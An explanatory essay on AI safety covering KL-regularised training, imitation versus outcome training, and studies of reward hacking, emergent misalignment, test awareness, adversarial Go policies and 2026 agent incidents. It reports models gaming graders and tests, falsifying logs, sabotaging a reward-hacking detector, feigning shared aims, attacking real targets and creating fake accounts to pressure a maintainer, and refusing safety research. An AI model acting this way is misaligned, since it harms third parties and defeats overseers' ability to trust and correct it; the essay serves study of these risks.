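KL divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the new model's own answers. A KL budget limits only this average, whereas a quantilizer limits the largest increase for any answer.

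To find what a budget allows, suppose that the base model takes some harmful action with probability b and that training raises this to p. The cheapest way to do so is to multiply the probability of every answer containing the action by p/b and to shrink all the others by a common factor. The cost is

p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)).

For b = one in a million and p = 0.76, the first term is 0.76 × ln(760,000), or about 10.29, and the second is about −0.34. The total is 9.95, so a budget of 10 nats lets a one-in-a-million action reach a probability of about 76%, and with 13.8 nats it can become certain.

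| Method | Highest possible probability of a one-in-a-million action |
|---|---|
| Exact imitation | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best of 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| KL budget of 4.6 nats | about 38% |
| KL budget of 10 nats | about 76% |

If no probability rises more than 100-fold, the KL divergence can't exceed ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. But a probability can rise more than 100-fold while the divergence stays within that limit. Under a limit of 10 nats, even an action with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ could reach about 4%.

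These are worst cases, which arise only if the reward favors the harmful action and training finds it. A system that learns by trial and error may never try an action that it has only a one-in-a-million chance of taking.

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward instead of setting a fixed budget. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result of such training, which gives each answer a probability proportional to

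B(x) exp(R(x)/β),

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a one-in-a-million answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0. At β = 0.1, its probability rises to about 2%. At β = 0.05, it rises to 99.8%. Halving the penalty turns a rare answer into an almost certain one.

### The teacher who said nothing

The calculations so far treat the base model as if it were the human demonstrator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that if humans never take an action but the base model gives it a small probability, a reinforcement learner can take that action often while staying close to the base model. The learner's KL divergence from the humans is then infinite.

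They argue that a good imitator must give such actions some probability. Suppose it considers every possible computer program as a description of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that describes a decent person, another behaves identically until some new event happens, then does whatever gets the most reward. Both programs fit all past data equally well. If the second program is 14 bits longer, its weight is at least 2⁻¹⁴ of the first's, and a reinforcement learner can switch to it with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 × ln 2, or 9.7 nats.

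More data helps surprisingly little, because new events keep happening and the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The trained system played a teacher, the original base model played a student, and the teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to leave its turns empty. The student's replies were then empty too, which counted as neutral and earned half a point. Short turns also made room for more turns. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model gave further silence a high probability.

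With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. Ten nats are enough to turn a 1 in 22,026 chance into a certainty, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,026 real teaching conversations looks like this. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat teacher's about 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

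The experiment supports the claim that behaviour can change lastingly within a KL budget. It is weaker evidence that the base model gave silence more probability than its training data did, because the team didn't count blank conversations in that data, and web pages contain empty templates. The team also acknowledges that current systems are too weak to show the failure their theorem describes, and that silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

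They propose measuring KL divergence from the cautious imitator that asks for help. Because that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, a system within 10 nats of it is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. This rules out anything the demonstrator would never do. But the figures in the table don't change, so an action the demonstrator takes one time in a million could still reach a probability of 76%. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of the cautious imitator for a large language model.

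### Which ways of exceeding people keep the guarantee?

*When to use quantilization* calls imitation theoretically safe but suggests that it can produce only a faster kind of human intelligence, not a better one. The experiments on transcendence show that this is a little too pessimistic. If a lawyer and a cryptographer each write mostly about their own field, a model that imitates both can outperform either of them overall without any change to its probabilities. Its chance of doing something harmful is then a weighted average of theirs, so the safety guarantee still holds in full.

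Lowering the temperature breaks the safety argument for exact imitation, because the model is no longer an exact copy. In a single decision, a lower temperature makes rare actions rarer, which is good for safety unless the most common action is the harmful one. Over a long plan, it can make a rare outcome common. Suppose that a harmful plan has 100 steps, each with one right action, and that people take the right action 90% of the time. They will complete the plan about once in 38,000 attempts. A model at temperature zero, which always takes the most common action, will complete it every time. Each step has become only about 11% likelier, but the model no longer makes the mistakes that almost always stop people from finishing.

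If a model combines two facts from different sources that nobody has ever known together, no demonstrator has shown what people do with them, so the theorem about matching recorded behaviour doesn't apply. One can still hope that the model will act as a decent person who knew both facts would. The imitator that asks for help would be safer here, though it would tend to ask exactly when it was about to go beyond its sources.

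Best-of-n sampling and quantilization give a weaker guarantee than imitation does. They can make a harmful plan more likely than it would be under imitation, but by no more than a known factor, as long as they select among whole plans and not at each step separately. Training on outcomes has no such limit unless developers impose one. AlphaGo Zero is the extreme case because it learned without human demonstrations.

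### Does predicting people make a system like them?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky questions whether a system that behaves like people would resemble them in other ways. An actress can play a clumsy character perfectly without being clumsy. He writes that predicting a person is a different and harder task than being one, so it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as people do. If they don't, their humanlike behaviour in familiar situations is weak evidence of how they would behave in unfamiliar ones.

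Readers objected that Yudkowsky's post draws a conclusion about the trained model from an argument about the training task. One also pointed out that text that manipulated people and took over the world would be a prediction error, because no human source would have produced it. That is true of a model that succeeds at its task, but Yudkowsky is concerned about what else a model might do when given something new.

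To predict people who make plans, a model may need internal machinery for planning, and Yudkowsky has suggested that this machinery might pursue its own ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that the machinery must be given a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of what those actions do. When it works out how a person would order computer parts by email, the result is a prediction about emails, and no emails are sent.

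They also consider whether a hidden planner might imitate people during training in order to act differently later. They argue that the planner would have no reason to believe in a world that lasts beyond the next adjustment of the network. Also, if all it does in training is approve the output of another part that imitates people, it contributes nothing, and training should gradually repurpose it. They concede that this isn't conclusive. One of their reasons also looks weaker now, because they assume that the planner never observes a neural network affecting the world, and developers now train on text that contains many reports of neural networks doing so.

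A model with no hidden planner could still produce harmful output. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues discuss using a model purely as a predictor, for example by prompting it to continue a document that begins like an outstanding research paper. The model might infer that an AI system wrote the paper, and then predict what that system would write, including anything harmful.

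The risk grows with the quality of the work requested. Suppose that AI systems write 1% of papers, and that one in 100 of their papers is brilliant, while only one in 100,000 papers by people is. A brilliant paper then has about a 91% chance of being by an AI system. A model that predicts such a paper accurately is no longer imitating people, so people's good record is little evidence of what the model will write. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing circumstances in which a human author is more likely. This becomes harder as more of the training text comes from models, some of them trained on outcomes.

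### Imitation and the pursuit of results

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is more optimistic than Yudkowsky about imitation, but he expects whatever replaces it to be very dangerous by default. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he writes that an AI system can achieve impressive things in only two practical ways: by imitating skilled people, or through consequentialism, his term for searching for actions that bring about desired results. He thinks imitators aren't ruthless by default, because the people they imitate aren't, while consequentialist systems are ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

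Byrnes believes that current language models owe nearly all their abilities to imitation. He cites Yue and colleagues' finding that base models, given many attempts, catch up with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. He argues that if language models keep relying on imitation, they will never go far beyond human knowledge, and developers will eventually build something else that does. If developers do find a way to take language models that far, he thinks it will be by making them pursue results. He expects the resulting AI to be ruthless in either case, unless there is a technical breakthrough.

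To explain what he means by going far beyond human knowledge, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position would develop new sciences, but he thinks today's models could not. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and over the centuries that process would matter more than anything they had learned from people. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he adds that if developers solved this by repeatedly retraining a model on new data, the learning would come from the retraining and not from imitation.

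One reader of the 2026 essay replied that people invent things without being ruthless, because they have social instincts, and asked why a model couldn't learn to imitate the whole process. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not how that person learns, at least not well enough to apply it to a completely new subject. The reader also noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, which is a reason to be less sure that abilities come mostly from imitation.

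Byrnes published the essay in February, before the autumn's proofs. Those results make it harder to say that language models can't get beyond the written record, though none is comparable to centuries of progress in a sealed box. They don't refute his conclusion, because the models had probably been trained on outcomes and so may belong on the other side of his dilemma. His claim that there is nothing in between is weaker, since a model could get most of its habits from people and some additional skill from outcomes. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* describes today's outcome training as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, and the interviewer sought him out after being surprised that Claude Code had become so capable while still behaving well. Experiments would have to show whether models can be given more outcome training without changing the habits they learned from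 people, because the theorems don't settle it.

### Treating a statement as something someone said

Yoshua Bengio, who worked on the KL paper with Cohen, proposed Scientist AI with colleagues in 2025. It would explain observations and answer questions rather than imitate people or pursue results. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe it as having one part that forms theories about the world and another that uses them to work out the probability of an answer.

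A Scientist AI is designed to treat a sentence in its training text as evidence that someone said it, not as a fact. An ordinary base model asked to continue an advertisement for a vitamin pill predicts what advertisers write. A Scientist AI would also estimate how likely they were to write it if the pill didn't work. Suppose sellers say their pill works 95% of the time when it does and 90% of the time when it doesn't. If the pill had a 50% chance of working beforehand, their claim raises that only to 51%. If a trial would report a benefit 80% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't, a reported benefit raises the probability from 50% to 94%.

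A careful person treats testimony this way, and doing so could let a system go beyond its sources without amplifying their most popular mistakes. But like the reader of the three almanacs, the system has to work out how reliable different speakers are, and the record may not contain enough information to do that. If nearly every author accepts the same false theory for the same reason, carefully tracking who said what may not reveal the error.

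The imitation argument doesn't show that a Scientist AI is safe, because the system isn't meant to behave like a person. Its safety depends on having no goals and giving honest probabilities. People could still use it to pursue their own goals by asking which plan would work best and then carrying it out. Dung and Mai mention a more cautious use, as a guardrail that checks actions proposed by other AI systems. It could block any action whose estimated chance of serious harm was above, say, one in a million, but its estimates would then need to be accurate for very rare events in unfamiliar situations, where imitators also have trouble.

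The long-term plan is to train the system from scratch with a different objective from the one developers use now. Dung and Mai say it would take substantial research to find out whether the method can work with the usual sequence of pre-training, demonstrations and human feedback. They also warn that developers may skip any safety technique that reduces performance too much.

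## Evidence on whether outcome-trained models stay predictable

If a model's habits come from people, people can use what they know about one another to predict what it will do. Outcome training could weaken that advantage, and how much this matters depends on what one wants to predict. A spectator who knows only the ratings of a grandmaster and a beginner can be almost certain who will win, without knowing how either plays or foreseeing any moves. But to foresee all the grandmaster's moves, the spectator would have to be able to play as well as the grandmaster.

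The spectator might also want to know how the grandmaster's rare losses will happen. With a human player there are good guesses, such as tiredness or a shortage of time. Similarly, the developers of a model that writes programs may be confident that a program will pass its tests, but not know whether the model will write correct code or tamper with the tests, or what it will do if it can't do either.

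The results of outcome training are often the easiest thing to forecast. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a model's score on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve as its developers use more computing power for outcome training. They predicted the rest of a very long run from its early part. Particular actions are harder to forecast, though perhaps not much harder in Go, where AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network was only slightly worse at predicting professionals' moves than the network trained on human games.

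### Scores that stop measuring the task

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The score can stay high while the model's behaviour gets worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer questions with a search engine. The reward included separate points for searching a lot, using the right format and producing citations that looked well grounded. At first the score and the accuracy rose together. Later the score was about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions the model answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The developers doubled the maximum length, which did not help because the reward still gave points for appearing to do research.

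Anyone who reads that list of points can see, at least in hindsight, what the model would do, but the timing is less obvious. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to exploit AI judges that favored certain words or self-praising answers. When hacking began and how fast it grew varied widely between runs. In two other settings, hacking never appeared, perhaps because the model so rarely did what the judge would have overrated.

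More training doesn't always increase reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that doubling training from 400 to 800 steps on an easy set of programming problems barely changed hacking or performance. Using easier problems had also reduced hacking overall, presumably because a model that can solve a problem legitimately has less to gain from hacking.

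A model's behaviour after training also depends on the starting model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning two families of open models on one set of exploits and testing them on others. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models hacked more often whether or not they were asked to, while Alibaba's Qwen models did so only when a prompt explicitly asked for it. Someone who knew only how the two families were fine-tuned would have expected both to behave the same way.

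### Whether cheating spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, reported that cheating on programming tests can spread to other behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic started with a pre-trained model and told it about several ways to cheat, either through invented documents or in its prompt. They then gave it outcome training on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training of commercial models, choosing tasks where the cheats would work.

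The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. Around the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests of quite different kinds of misbehaviour, which the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with human feedback made the model behave well in conversations but not when it worked as an agent.

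The team found three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and changing the prompt. For the last, called inoculation prompting, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated on more than 99% of attempts, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The rewarded actions were much the same, so whether cheating led to other misbehaviour must have depended on what the model had learned about the meaning of those actions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

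Outsiders couldn't check the result directly because Anthropic's tasks and models are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In one version, they trained two sizes each of Olmo and GPT-OSS on about 70,000 invented documents describing the cheats. After outcome training, both Olmo models cheated reliably, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

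The misbehaviour spread unevenly. In one of the worst runs, the smaller Olmo model misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests. But it framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, and its average on the other five was about 2.4%. In a second run that differed only in its random seed, the model framed the colleague 39% of the time. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models in the same way but with the cheats disabled, which are a better comparison than the untrained model. The larger Olmo was clearly worse than its control. The difference was less certain for the smaller one, because its control had also become more prone to misbehave.

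Two other findings from Golechha and colleagues make it hard to blame outcome training alone. The invented documents raised the misbehaviour of two of the four models before any outcome training, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. And when they combined the documents with prompts about cheating, the larger GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but misbehaved less than before. Inoculation prompting also seemed to have the opposite of its intended effect, with the most misbehaviour under a prompt that asked for hacks, though they agree that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much.

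*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can appear to fix this sort of misbehaviour when they have only hidden it until something in the context triggers it.

### Teaching good character first

Developers often teach a model a set of principles and hope it keeps them through later training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (*It's Just a Small Weapon*, 2026) tested whether this happens with a small GPT-OSS model. They taught copies of the model five rules, including to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation, and confirmed that the copies had learned at least the rules that were easy to measure. Then they rewarded the copies and the original for breaking the rules.

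The original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on programming tasks that could be completed only by cheating. The copies with character training learned to cheat too, but they still gamed the score less than the original did on short written tasks unlike those used in outcome training.

In a second experiment, models were rewarded for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, and the copies did so for 60%. After 120 steps, the gap had almost closed. A copy trained without the rule against harm changed about as slowly as the others, so that rule did not cause the delay.

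The copies still consulted their rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that the rules did not apply, in one case because the weapon was small. The original did this before only 34% of its harmful answers. Someone who knew the copies' rules could have predicted the subject of their excuses but would have wrongly predicted their behavior.

### One model at several stages of training

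Commercial models differ in their training text, safety training and size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of outcome training. A better method is to compare copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Few researchers outside the largest companies can do this with a leading model, but two studies have followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its outcome training, before it received any safety training.

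In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) measured how often the model reasoned about who might be checking or scoring it. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which it remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training, although its training had not included tests like these. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because the length hardly changed on one of the tests. On another, remarks about the test became more common during training when the researchers told the model that a *high* score would stop OpenAI from releasing it, but not when they said a low score would.

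o3's actions changed less than its reasoning. Its rate of misbehaviour fluctuated but ended about where it began, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no instance where it adopted a villainous character. o3 also very rarely succeeded at reward hacking during training, so it may not have learned the habit that caused trouble in Anthropic's experiment.

The later stages of training had mixed effects. Between the end of this outcome training and the released version, o3's rate of falsifying logs in one test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, but its rate of misbehaviour in the test where a high score would block its release rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The model mentioned oversight much less in the first test and more in the second. The researchers could not yet tell whether the improvement in the first test came from better motives or from the model no longer stating its reasoning about oversight.

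Reasoning about a grader isn't the same as obeying one. To measure obedience, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of each saved model on opposite sets of invented documents. One set said that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python and that some other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the ordinary way. The other set reversed the two preferences. If r is how often a copy uses the compact form, the measure is

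gap = r(grader wants it, other authority doesn't) − r(other authority wants it, grader doesn't).

If the first copy uses the compact form 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero.

The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow over o3's outcome training. The gaps between the other authorities stayed near zero, which suggests that the growth didn't come only from later versions learning more from documents. The researchers saw the same pattern with honesty. When deciding whether to keep a promise to its supervisor, a late version of o3 was influenced much more than an early one by what it believed the grader would reward. In a simpler example, a late version answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray piece of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

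Whether this is a loss of predictability depends on who is predicting. Someone who knew what the grader rewarded could have forecast the late version's choices better than the early version's, while someone who relied on what a decent programmer does when a user asks for an odd number would have done worse. But after release there may be no grader, and no one knows what a model will then assume earns a reward. The evidence also comes mainly from one training run at one company, although two open models that other researchers had trained to hack gave results in the same direction. In one of them, the gap on loops was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

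Some of a model's internal representations seem to change very little during outcome training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared a model's representations of three concepts, including taking a shortcut, before and after this training. Each concept's two representations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. A detector built on the base model should therefore still recognise the concept of a shortcut after training. But a model can act on a concept more often even if its representation of that concept stays the same, so the similarity isn't enough to predict what the model will do.

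### Strong systems with strange weaknesses

The clearest case of an unforeseen failure comes from Go. KataGo is a program that learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent purely to find KataGo's weaknesses. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the opponent. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the opponent's strategy and, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a bot based on KataGo.

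Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): two kinds of additional training and a different type of network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three defended programs.

KataGo's rating would have predicted its results against ordinary opponents very well, but it was useless here. Outcome training may not have caused the weakness. Image classifiers, which learn from labels that people supply, have similar blind spots, and Marks and colleagues describe strings of near-gibberish that make language models comply with harmful requests. But millions of games with fixed rules and a reliable verifier did not remove the weakness from the Go programs.

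Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give a general reason why testing can miss such faults. Two networks can do equally well on their training data by different methods and then behave differently on anything new. They also describe a theory in which a learner with n examples favors whichever solution has the lower value of

nℓ + λ ln n,

where ℓ is the solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a crude solution has an error 0.001 higher than the intended one, but a complexity 10 lower. The learner favors the crude solution until n reaches about 117,000, then switches. A model could therefore change its method late in training even though its task stayed the same. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, so it is only a rough guide to real training.

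Current language models also make mistakes where people would not think to check for them. Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, has 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to get every repeat and close variant of a question right. For comparison, a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get five in a row right about 86% of the time. Some of the mistakes evidently appear on some attempts and not others, so users could not avoid them all by learning which questions to avoid.

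Outcome training probably doesn't explain this. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the questions were drawn from ones that some model had already got wrong. Marks and colleagues similarly attribute odd errors, such as a model's statement that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to limits in the underlying network. They compare the network to a writer who has a character say something false because the writer doesn't know it is false.

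### Incidents and cheating rates in 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI set several models a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

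AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off some of the models' safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that under those conditions attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". His view of the general result is reasonable, but he gave it afterwards, and AISI had evidently not planned for such attacks. It would have been much harder to foresee that a model would invent a second person to vouch for its code.

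The model's own statements also predicted its behaviour poorly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in replays of the test, the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The investigation found similar results in models from other companies. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents identified the same sort of biased reasoning, along with a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Training that rewards only completion might be expected to make a model pursue tasks at others' expense, but ambitious people do this too, and none of these investigations compared versions of Mythos 5 with more and less outcome training.

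Newer models did better in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being tested.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. Across the 25 scenarios in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, they ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested attempted to cheat at least sometimes, with no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, matter a good deal.

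The low rates are good evidence that a model can have extensive outcome training without cheating often, because OpenAI has relied on such training since o1. They don't establish that the amount of outcome training makes no difference, since companies don't publish that amount and the models differ in nearly everything else. OpenAI's recent history also suggests that developers can't be sure in advance what a round of training will produce. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Within about two months, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list.

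Serious misbehaviour is not universal, either. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to take part in the research.

### Characters learned from text

Marks and colleagues offer the most developed argument that models will remain predictable in human terms. They say a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, because predicting what someone writes next requires some account of what that person wants and believes. In their view, later training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. They therefore suggest predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond that way.

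This accounts for the spread of cheating. Someone who secretly puts faults in a customer's code is more likely than average to be malicious, so training a model to do this also makes other malicious behaviour more likely. If the customer asked for faulty code, writing it is not evidence of malice, which is why inoculation prompting can work. Some evidence from inside a model also supports this explanation. Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o that found a pattern of internal activity that controls this kind of spread and also appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters.

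On this account a model's vices also come from testimony, so avoiding training on outcomes would not be enough to make a model safe. Human testimony is full of lying and betrayal, and it includes decades of fiction about AI systems that turn on their makers. When researchers began a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Its later training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

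The account does not easily explain o3's misbehaviour, which did not resemble that of any obvious villain. If a suitable character can always be found afterwards, such as a student who cares only about the grade in o3's case, the account explains behaviour without predicting it. It predicts more firmly that dangerous behaviour will come from recognisable traits, such as ambition or resentment, and not from drives that no person has.

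Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. AlphaGo Zero learned to pursue a goal without any human character to draw on, so outcome training can create that ability from scratch. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, and it learns to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. Each character might be ordinary and indifferent to engagement, but the system as a whole would pursue it. Someone who understood every character would still be unable to predict which one would appear next.

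They expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals of this kind. During 2025, when developers greatly increased such training, they did not find that the account became a worse guide to how assistants behave. That is an impression from people who work closely with the models. No published experiment has yet measured it by giving copies of one base model steadily larger amounts of outcome training and asking people to predict each copy's behavior.

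## Studies of people and weaker models judging a system that knows more

People who can't predict what a system will do may still be able to check what it tells them, but checking gets harder once the system knows more than they do. A language model first learns from human testimony. When an overseer asks a more knowledgeable model whether a drug is safe, the roles are reversed, and the overseer has to learn from the model's testimony and decide when to believe it.

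In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. The philosopher John Hardwig had called laypeople's reliance on experts "blind", because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman answered that a layperson can have good grounds for thinking one expert has better reasons than the other, without sharing those reasons. He listed five possible sources of these grounds: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), evidence of bias, and track records.

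### Choosing between experts when the experts are copies

A layperson usually can't check the technical premises of an expert's argument, but may notice that one of two experts answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman considers this a fallible sign of greater expertise. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can give them too. Smoothness is even weaker evidence of expertise when it comes from a language model, which has learned from text by confident experts and then from people's preferences between responses, and can write just as fluently when it is wrong.

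Agreement from other experts helps only if they could have disagreed. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Asking a hundred followers adds nothing to asking the guru, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as he is. If X and Y are the events that two experts assert a claim H, their joint testimony multiplies the odds on H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

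Suppose a claim starts with even odds, and an expert who is right 90% of the time says it is true. The odds become 9 to 1, so the claim is now 90% likely. Agreement from a second, fully independent expert of the same quality would multiply the odds by 9 again and raise the probability to 98.8%. But if the second expert is just as likely to agree with the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the agreement leaves the probability at 90%.

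Two runs of one AI model are close to this second case. Models from different companies are somewhat more independent, but the research on shared mistakes suggests they are often wrong on the same questions. If a second model agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, their agreement raises the probability that the first is right only from 90% to 91.4%.

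A copy of a model may be especially bad at judging a fault it shares. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The team built oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but tended to miss its own. The same pattern appeared in 20 models with secret words. This also weakens Goldman's third source, appraisals by other experts, when the appraiser and the system it appraises share a base model.

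Bias is often easier for a layperson to discover than a technical error. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI system has no financial stake, but its training may have rewarded it for pleasing raters or finishing tasks, and users rarely know what was rewarded. Goldman also warns that a bias shared by a whole field is particularly hard for outsiders to see, and copies of one model would share any bias from their training.

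Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the layperson's best evidence. Most people can't predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still see whether the repair worked. An expert who keeps giving correct answers to questions with thousands of possible answers is unlikely to be guessing.

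Copying helps the overseer here, because developers can ask a model 10,000 questions and the resulting record applies to every copy, whereas nobody can put a human surgeon through 10,000 test operations. But the record has to include the right kind of question. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities.

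A good record also does not rule out rare failures. A model with a 1% error rate will still answer 300 questions in a row correctly about 5% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The record can also cover only answers that someone was eventually able to check, while overseers most need help with answers that no one can check.

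A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more sceptical about the whole project of choosing between experts. It agrees with Goldman, though, that laypeople have little chance of settling a technical dispute by assessing the issue themselves.

### True answers and believable answers

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners can see the diamond only through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The system has other sensors and can tell that the diamond is gone. How could the owners have trained it to answer no when they ask whether the diamond is still there?

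Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu used this example in a 2021 report to introduce the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows. The obvious method is to ask the system many questions, have people mark the answers, and reward the system for the ones they mark correct. A system could do well in this training either by reporting what is true or by reporting what a person looking at the same evidence would believe.

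A system that always tells the truth and a system that predicts what the people marking its answers believe earn the same reward as long as those people are right. When they are wrong, the second system earns more. If they mislabel 20 of 1,000 training questions, the truthful system loses 20 points and the other loses none. Better marking narrows the difference, but even perfect marking only produces a tie, and the two systems can still give different answers later, on questions that the people who marked their answers could not judge.

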